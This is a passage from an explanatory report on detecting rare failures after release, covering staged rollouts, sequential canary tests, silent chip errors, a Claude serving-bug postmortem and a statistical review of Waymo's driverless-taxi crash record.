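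Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Aircraft manufacturers keep trade secrets too, but the regulator that sees them can refuse to certify the airplane. METR could publish its disagreement but could not stop Anthropic from using or releasing a model.

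## Releasing in stages and watching for rare failures

After approval, the developer still faces the circular problem that *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes: only large-scale use can show whether a driverless car is safe enough for large-scale use. The usual compromise is a staged release, in which the developer gives the new version to a small share of users, watches for failures, and enlarges the share if few enough appear.

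*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues consider releasing in stages and watching for failures inevitable for driverless cars, because a safety claim made before release always has some chance of being wrong. Salako and Muhammad summarize Bishop and colleagues' method, "confidence bootstrapping". Each period of safe operation supports a prediction about the next one, so the developer can keep exposure low while the evidence is weakest.

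### How much each stage can show

Suppose a new version of the assistant fails once in a million requests. The table shows what one day at each stage would involve, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate if nobody noticed a failure that day.

| Share of traffic | Requests a day | Failures a day | Bound if people notice every failure | Bound if they notice 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
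| 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.1 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 | 3 in a million | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 10 million | 10 | 3 in 10 million | 3 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 100 million | 100 | 3 in 100 million | 3 in a million |
| 100% | 1 billion | 1,000 | 3 in a billion | 3 in 10 million |

At 1% of traffic, the assistant fails ten times a day. If people notice only 1% of failures, they notice one every ten days on average, and they need about 30 days to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one. By then the assistant has failed about 300 times.

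A full release would also reach the same 95% chance after 300 failures, but in about seven hours. A small stage therefore reduces the number of failures after someone notices one, but not the number before. If the developer needs two days to investigate and withdraw the version, it will fail about 20 more times at 1% of traffic, or 2,000 more times at full release.

Before a release begins, the developer should decide what will stop it. For the most severe failures, one confirmed case may be enough. Milder failures also happen with the old version, so the developer has to find out whether the new one is worse.

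### Looking repeatedly without raising false alarms

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix compares a new version of its software with the old one. In a canary test, the company randomly assigns a small number of users to either the new version or a copy of the old one. Both groups use the service under the same conditions, so a large difference in failures probably comes from the software.

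Engineers want to check the results constantly so that they can stop a bad release early. But an ordinary significance test has its stated false-alarm rate only if they run it once. With a 5% test, checking after each of five equal batches of data raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%, and checking after each of 20 raises it to about 25%. Netflix adopted sequential tests because its developers were repeating ordinary ones in this way.

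A sequential test allows any number of looks. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the new version is no worse. Suppose 1% of the assistant's traffic goes to the new version and another 1% to the old one. If both fail equally often, the next failure is equally likely to come from either. The developer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the new version fails three times as often, in which case 75% of failures would come from it. Each failure then multiplies the stake:

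failure from the new version: 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5

failure from the old version: 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5

If the versions are equally good, the average multiplier is 1, so the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every failure, stop the release if the stake reaches $20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test.

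If the old version fails once per million requests and the new one three times, the stake will reach $20 after about 24 failures on average. The two groups produce 40 failures a day, so this takes about 15 hours if the developer notices all of them. If the developer notices only 1%, it takes two months, and the new version fails about 1,800 times in the meantime.

A bet on a threefold increase may never raise an alarm if the true increase is only 20%. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) solves this by spreading the bet over many possible changes. The test uses only the group that each event came from, so swings in traffic that affect both groups cancel out. At one streaming company, a bug that affected about 60% of devices reduced the number of videos starting in the group with the new version. The test detected this in less than a second, but rare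 failures provide far less data.

A sequential test could run indefinitely if the two versions don't differ. Lindon and colleagues therefore end it once any remaining difference is too small to matter, which also sets a maximum sample size. They compare whole distributions as well as averages, because two versions can have the same average delay before a video starts even if one has many more very long delays.

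A poorly chosen measure may have almost no power to detect a change, as *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns. For example, counting an assistant's refusals would probably not reveal that it had started making up more facts. Checking answers by hand is slow, but *CENTRY* (2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines many automatic labels with a few true ones and still limits false alarms.

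### How much evidence survives an update

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) says that when a developer updates a system, uncertainty about the effect of the change often outweighs the information in the old data. For machine-learned components, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that using data from earlier versions at all is probably infeasible, because the models are hard to explain.

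In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the updated car needed about 170 million more miles if its developer was only 80% sure that the new version was no worse. A longer record for the old version could reduce this only slightly, because their formula requires the new version to drive at least 160 million miles without a death however far the old one had driven. A record of 10 billion miles for the old version would raise the requirement to about 260 million.

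The requirement rises because the formula has to allow for the worst case, in which a dangerous new version follows a nearly perfect old one. A very long clean record makes it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect, which makes this case more likely too.

When a developer is 99% sure that the update did no harm, the new version needs no further testing if the old one drove between about 93 million and 14 billion miles without a death. Evidence that a change is harmless can therefore be more useful than additional miles on the old version.

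Frequent updates also limit how much evidence the developer can collect about any one version. If the developer replaces the assistant every two weeks, a version with 1% of traffic handles 140 million requests. If people notice 1% of failures and see none, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.1 per million, which is too high to show that the version meets a limit of one in a million.

### Processors that pass their tests and still miscalculate

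Computer chips provide some of the best data on small faults that escape testing. A slightly defective processor may occasionally return a wrong result without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few such cores per several thousand machines.

More recent estimates are that around one chip in 1,000 silently corrupts data. Meta (2025) gives that figure for its devices. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues at Google, 2025) estimates that manufacturing tests miss about 5,000 defective chips per million, at least ten times the industry's target, and that about 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. In Google's tests, a typical chip of this kind gave one wrong output every 51 days (820,000 per billion hours). If real work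 triggers errors as often as the tests did, a fleet of a million chips would produce about 20 wrong outputs a day.

Google found most of the defective machines on one widely used server platform only after putting them into service.

| How Google found the defect | Share of defective machines |
|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 12% |
| Tests on machines in service or offline for repair | 29% |
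| Investigation of suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into important software | 10% |

Meta runs short tests alongside normal work and longer ones during maintenance. The short tests found 70% of the corruptions within 15 days, according to Data Center Knowledge. Only the maintenance tests could detect the other 30%, as Meta (2022) reported. A newer Meta tool, which looks for suspicious patterns in software errors instead of running tests, outperformed the testing-based methods by 41%.

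The same problem affects the graphics processors (GPUs) that train AI models. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Standard tests there missed over 60% of such devices. Only 25% of the faults appeared in testing before deployment, while 40% appeared about a year after deployment. To find a faulty GPU, the researchers take the training work that went wrong, repeat it exactly on two groups of machines, and look for any difference in the results.

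*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check calculations during training and use idle moments to verify suspicious ones. The checks found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, equivalent to one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Most had not triggered the training software's own alarms. The checks slowed training by 0.86%. On one faulty GPU, only one of 50 identical runs of a small training program went wrong. At that rate, a tester would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

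### Three bugs that degraded Claude

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that on August 5, one bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to traffic distribution on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

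Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, and sometimes dropped the most probable next word from a model's options. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had released changes to small groups first. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

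An average score can easily hide such a bug. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of benchmark questions correctly, but 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points. An ordinary test would need about a million questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Comparing the two types of server directly would need only about 80 questions on each.

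Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the other two changes, and added tests for unexpected characters. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on its live systems. Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the routing error began.

### Estimating the failures nobody reports

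*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends collecting reports from users and outside researchers to find problems that automated monitoring misses. The number of reports depends on how often the system fails and on the share of failures that people report. If news coverage raises that share from 1% to 3%, reports will triple even if the failure rate stays the same. Official reports, such as those the UN regulations require from carmakers, can't include failures that nobody noticed.

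A developer with two separate sources of reports can estimate the total from their overlap. Suppose an automatic monitor finds 200 failures in a week, users report 50, and 10 appear in both lists. The monitor found 10 of the 50 failures that users reported, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all failures, the total is

200 × 50 ÷ 10 = 1,000

This estimate assumes that the monitor is no more likely to find a failure that users report than one they don't. If the monitor and users both mainly find obvious failures, the true total is higher than the estimate.

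Failure reports are more useful if they identify the version and the circumstances. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends linking each failure to its analysis and corrective action. It also suggests tracking the model version, tools and memory settings so engineers can compare failure rates before and after a fix.

### Patching, restricting or withdrawing

A data center can remove a faulty chip, but when the fault is in software that every copy shares, the developer has to patch it, restrict how people use the system, or withdraw the version. A patch takes time and may not work. Waymo, for example, had to repair how its cars handled closed lanes more than once. A restriction can take effect much sooner but may not prevent every failure. Withdrawal stops the failures but leaves users without the service or returns them to an older version with its own faults.

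Suppose the fully released assistant fails 1,000 times a day. A patch will take ten days and has an 80% chance of working. There will be no time for a second patch within the month. Switching off one feature would immediately prevent 90% of the failures.

| Response | Expected failures over 30 days |
|---|---|
| Patch only | 14,000 |
| Restrict, then lift the restriction as soon as the patch is ready | 5,000 |
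| Restrict, then lift the restriction only after three days with the patch and no noticed failure | 1,550 |
| Withdraw the version | None from this fault |

The three extra days help because, if the patch didn't work, there would still be 100 failures a day under the restriction. If people notice 1% of these failures, there is a 95% chance that someone will notice at least one within three days, and the developer can then keep the restriction in place.

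The choice also depends on severity. If each failure costs a user $10, the 1,550 failures would cost about $15,500, and withdrawing a service that answers a billion requests a day would probably do more harm. If one failure in 100 kills someone, about 15 people would die, and the developer should withdraw the version.

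## Judging a large fleet's record: driverless taxis

Waymo's driverless taxis have produced the fullest public record for testing claims about rare failures. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five areas. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had in the same places. These percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 for human drivers, and 3 serious ones, compared with 58.

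Chance can explain little of the gap between Waymo's injury crash rate and the human rate. With 183 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, while the human rate is 3.77. A mistake in how Waymo calculated the human rate would matter much more.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The two studies are not fully independent, because both use crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied.

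### How the comparison works

Both studies exclude freeways from the human figures because Waymo did most of its early driving on ordinary streets. Waymo also limits the human figures to passenger vehicles. Teoh and colleagues include all vehicles, since passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles.

Crash rates also differ between parts of a city. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8. If the fleet has 2.8 crashes per million miles, it matches the human average but has 42% fewer crashes than human drivers would have with the same mix of driving. Waymo adjusts its benchmark in this way.

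US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the rate for crashed vehicles.

The hardest problem is that Waymo has to report minor bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and raises the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%.

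Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from Waymo's figures and left the human figures unchanged. To decide which crashes to remove, they read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Their sample included 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, and the result depends heavily on which of these are counted.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
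|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly worth reporting | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly or possibly worth reporting | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The comparison in the last row is unfair because the human figure leaves out most minor bumps. The middle row also has some margin for error. Across all companies, the police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not worth reporting. If the same share of Waymo's discarded crashes belonged in the count, its rate would rise to about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate.

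### Why the results differ between cities

The table gives crashes per million miles, with Waymo's figure first and the human one second.

| City | Reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | Difference | Injury crashes (Waymo) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 and 4.63 | −76% | 0.56 and 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 and 2.40 | −35% | 0.67 and 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 and 4.01 | −71% | 0.86 and 2.49 | −65% |
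| Austin | 3.60 and 3.48 | +3% | 0.52 and 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | Not covered | | 0.81 and 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 1.28 and 4.06 | −68% | 0.67 and 3.77 | −82% |

The Austin result in the IIHS study is very weak evidence because it rests on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain. Part of it arises because one figure counts all reportable crashes and the other only those with injuries. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues also found a large reduction, from 1.27 to 0.31. But their human rate of 1.27 is less than a fifth of Waymo's human benchmark of 6.71. They used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark toward the dense streets where its cars drive and added unreported crashes. If we apply the same correction for unreported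 crashes to the 1.27 rate, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco is 64% below the corrected rate. The cars still do much better than people, but the size of the improvement depends on the benchmark.

### Objections and replies

Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that the average human driver is too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average driver does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that a benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would need mileage data that nobody has. It instead cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for people driving recent car models. This benchmark is stricter than the average driver but still includes drunk drivers.

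Another objection is that an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. This probably explains some of the reduction in injuries. But airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened.

Critics also suspect that cautious driverless taxis cause other drivers to run into them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. But a large share does not imply a high rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash becomes a smaller share of the total if its rate falls by more than the total rate does. A type whose rate falls by less becomes a larger share. Rear-end crashes make up 48% of Waymo's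 injury crashes, compared with 17% in its human benchmark, yet their rate is 48% lower than for human drivers.

Traffic injuries in San Francisco did not fall as Waymo expanded, with 2,896 in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025 (Streetsblog NYC, 2026), but Waymo probably drove too few miles for any effect to show clearly in these totals. It drove 13.5 million miles there in 2024, while people drove about 10.5 billion on the wider area's ordinary streets. Even if Waymo's cars had never crashed, the area's total would have changed by about 0.1%. Waymo's share within the city was larger, but yearly totals of this size vary by about 2% through chance alone.

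Quartz (2026) objects that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance, and this objection is harder to answer. Waymo acknowledges that its data include no appreciable snowfall and few freeway miles, so the record cannot support claims about driving in snow or on freeways.

### What the record shows about deaths

At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars by the end of June 2026. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability calls this crash the first fatal one involving a fully driverless car with nobody inside.

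The second crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Waymo's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, its car was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle struck its rear corner. Boing Boing (2025) reported that the rider fell into the road, where another car ran him over and drove away.

There may have been a third, but probably few more, because Waymo counts only three crashes with a serious injury or death. That count omits crashes for which the company could not get a police report. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) covers a later death, in Dallas in August, outside both the period and the five areas.

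Teoh and colleagues provide a suitable human rate. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, partly because a two-car crash that kills one person counts once for each car. At the rate of 2.2, we would expect about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

| Fatal crashes involving Waymo | Rate per 100 million miles | 95% confidence interval | Chance of so few at the human rate |
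|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.09 to 2.7 | 6% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.23 to 3.2 | 15% |

Waymo's rate is probably lower than the human rate of 2.2, but the interval in both rows includes 2.2, so the difference is not statistically significant. The human rate may also be too high for the streets Waymo uses. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow roads tend to have fewer deadly crashes. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report deaths separately.

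The record gives some reason to doubt that deaths have fallen by 95%, as serious injuries and deaths combined have. With a 95% reduction, the expected number of fatal crashes would be 0.3, and the chance of two or more would be only about 4%. Driverless cars may prevent most of the crashes that a careless driver in their place would cause, but do less to prevent a speeding driver from hitting them.

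The Waymo was not the first to hit someone in either of the two crashes. If we count only fatal crashes that a Waymo started, the total is zero and the upper confidence bound is 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the human rate would then also have to exclude drivers whom someone else hit. If that halved the human rate, it would also be 1.1, and the evidence would be borderline.

Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that the cars prevent deaths, but only to the extent that the simulation is realistic.

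The number of additional miles needed depends on how much safer the cars are. If their true rate of fatal crashes is a third of the human rate, a total of about 530 million miles would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that total in the second half of 2027, or sooner if it keeps growing. If the true rate is half the human rate, it would need about 1.1 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles is for a much smaller improvement of 20%.

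### Failures that the average hides

Waymo's crash rates combine data from every software version it has used, so a fault in one version can have little effect on the average. A fault that has not yet caused a crash has no effect on it.

The company released new software on August 20, 2025, and deployed it widely in mid-September. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the new version changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly classified themselves as blocking it, and drove on while children might still have been crossing. All 3,067 recalled cars had the fault.

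Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on September 22, and the company had updated every car by November 17. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. According to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email (Topka, 2025), the Austin school district alone had documented 19 violations. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were traveling to and from school.

Waymo's cars drove roughly 30 million miles in those two months, so 12 citations is one per 2.5 million miles. That rate looks low only because most miles involve no school bus. If, for illustration, a car meets a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles, the fleet had about 1,500 such encounters and failed in at least one of every 125. This fault is much easier to see in a rate per demand, here per encounter with a stopped school bus, than in a rate per mile.

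The update did not end the violations. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past. Because the assistant's answer caused this violation, correcting the August software fault could not have prevented it. Five human drivers also passed the same bus.

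In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. Both statements can be true, but neither is enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how many school buses the cars encountered.

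Crash rates also miss much of the harm from cars that stop in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not approved to use, and it stopped in the right lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, so the company's comparison does not count the crash. Police data also omit vehicles that were not touched, but reaching the edge of an approved area rarely causes a human driver to stop in a freeway lane.

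A whole fleet can stop at once. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo cars stranded in the streets. In April 2026, taxis run by Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped across Wuhan, including on freeways. Understanding AI reports that the Wuhan stoppage seems to have caused several crashes.

Remote assistance can turn a local difficulty into a common-cause failure, because all the cars depend on the same staff. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes a minute. That keeps about 17 people busy, so a team of 25 has time to spare. If a power cut makes every car ask six times an hour, the team receives 6,000 requests and can answer only 1,500. At the end of the hour, 4,500 requests are unanswered and many of the cars are still waiting. An average day's record would not show this problem. The operator would have to test the team against a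 citywide surge, or give the cars a safe way to proceed without an answer.

### Other operators

No other company publishes enough to allow a similar comparison. The United States requires operators to report crashes but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues could include only Waymo because the others release few or no mileage figures. The crash counts below come from Understanding AI. For Tesla, Zoox and May Mobility, they include crashes of cars with a safety driver aboard.

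| Operator | Published driverless mileage | Published crash record |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million miles through June 2026 | Individual crashes, with descriptions |
| Apollo Go | Over 118 million miles by February 2026 | No official crash data |
| Tesla | Little or none | 2 injury crashes in July 2025, then none through mid-March 2026; descriptions withheld |
| Zoox | Little or none | 5 injury crashes from August 2025 to mid-March 2026 |
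| May Mobility | Little or none | 2 injury crashes in the same period |

Tesla's seven or eight months without an injury crash could reflect safe cars or very little driving. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. A company with no injury crashes would need about 900,000 miles to show with 95% confidence that it does better than that, and a company with two would need about 1.9 million. A small operator could soon drive that far and, if it published its mileage, support a claim about injuries.

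A small operator drives far too few miles to show that its fatal crash rate is below the American human-driver rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles. That would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. An operator with one million such miles could rule out only rates more than 136 times the human rate. Apollo Go has driven nearly 136 million miles, but mileage alone is not enough to estimate its failure rate without its crash records. American drivers would also be the wrong benchmark for Chinese streets.

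Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage every month, broken down by location and by whether a human driver was supervising. They also warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future cities or to other companies. A competitor's cars run different software with different systematic faults, so Waymo's miles cannot substitute for the competitor's own.
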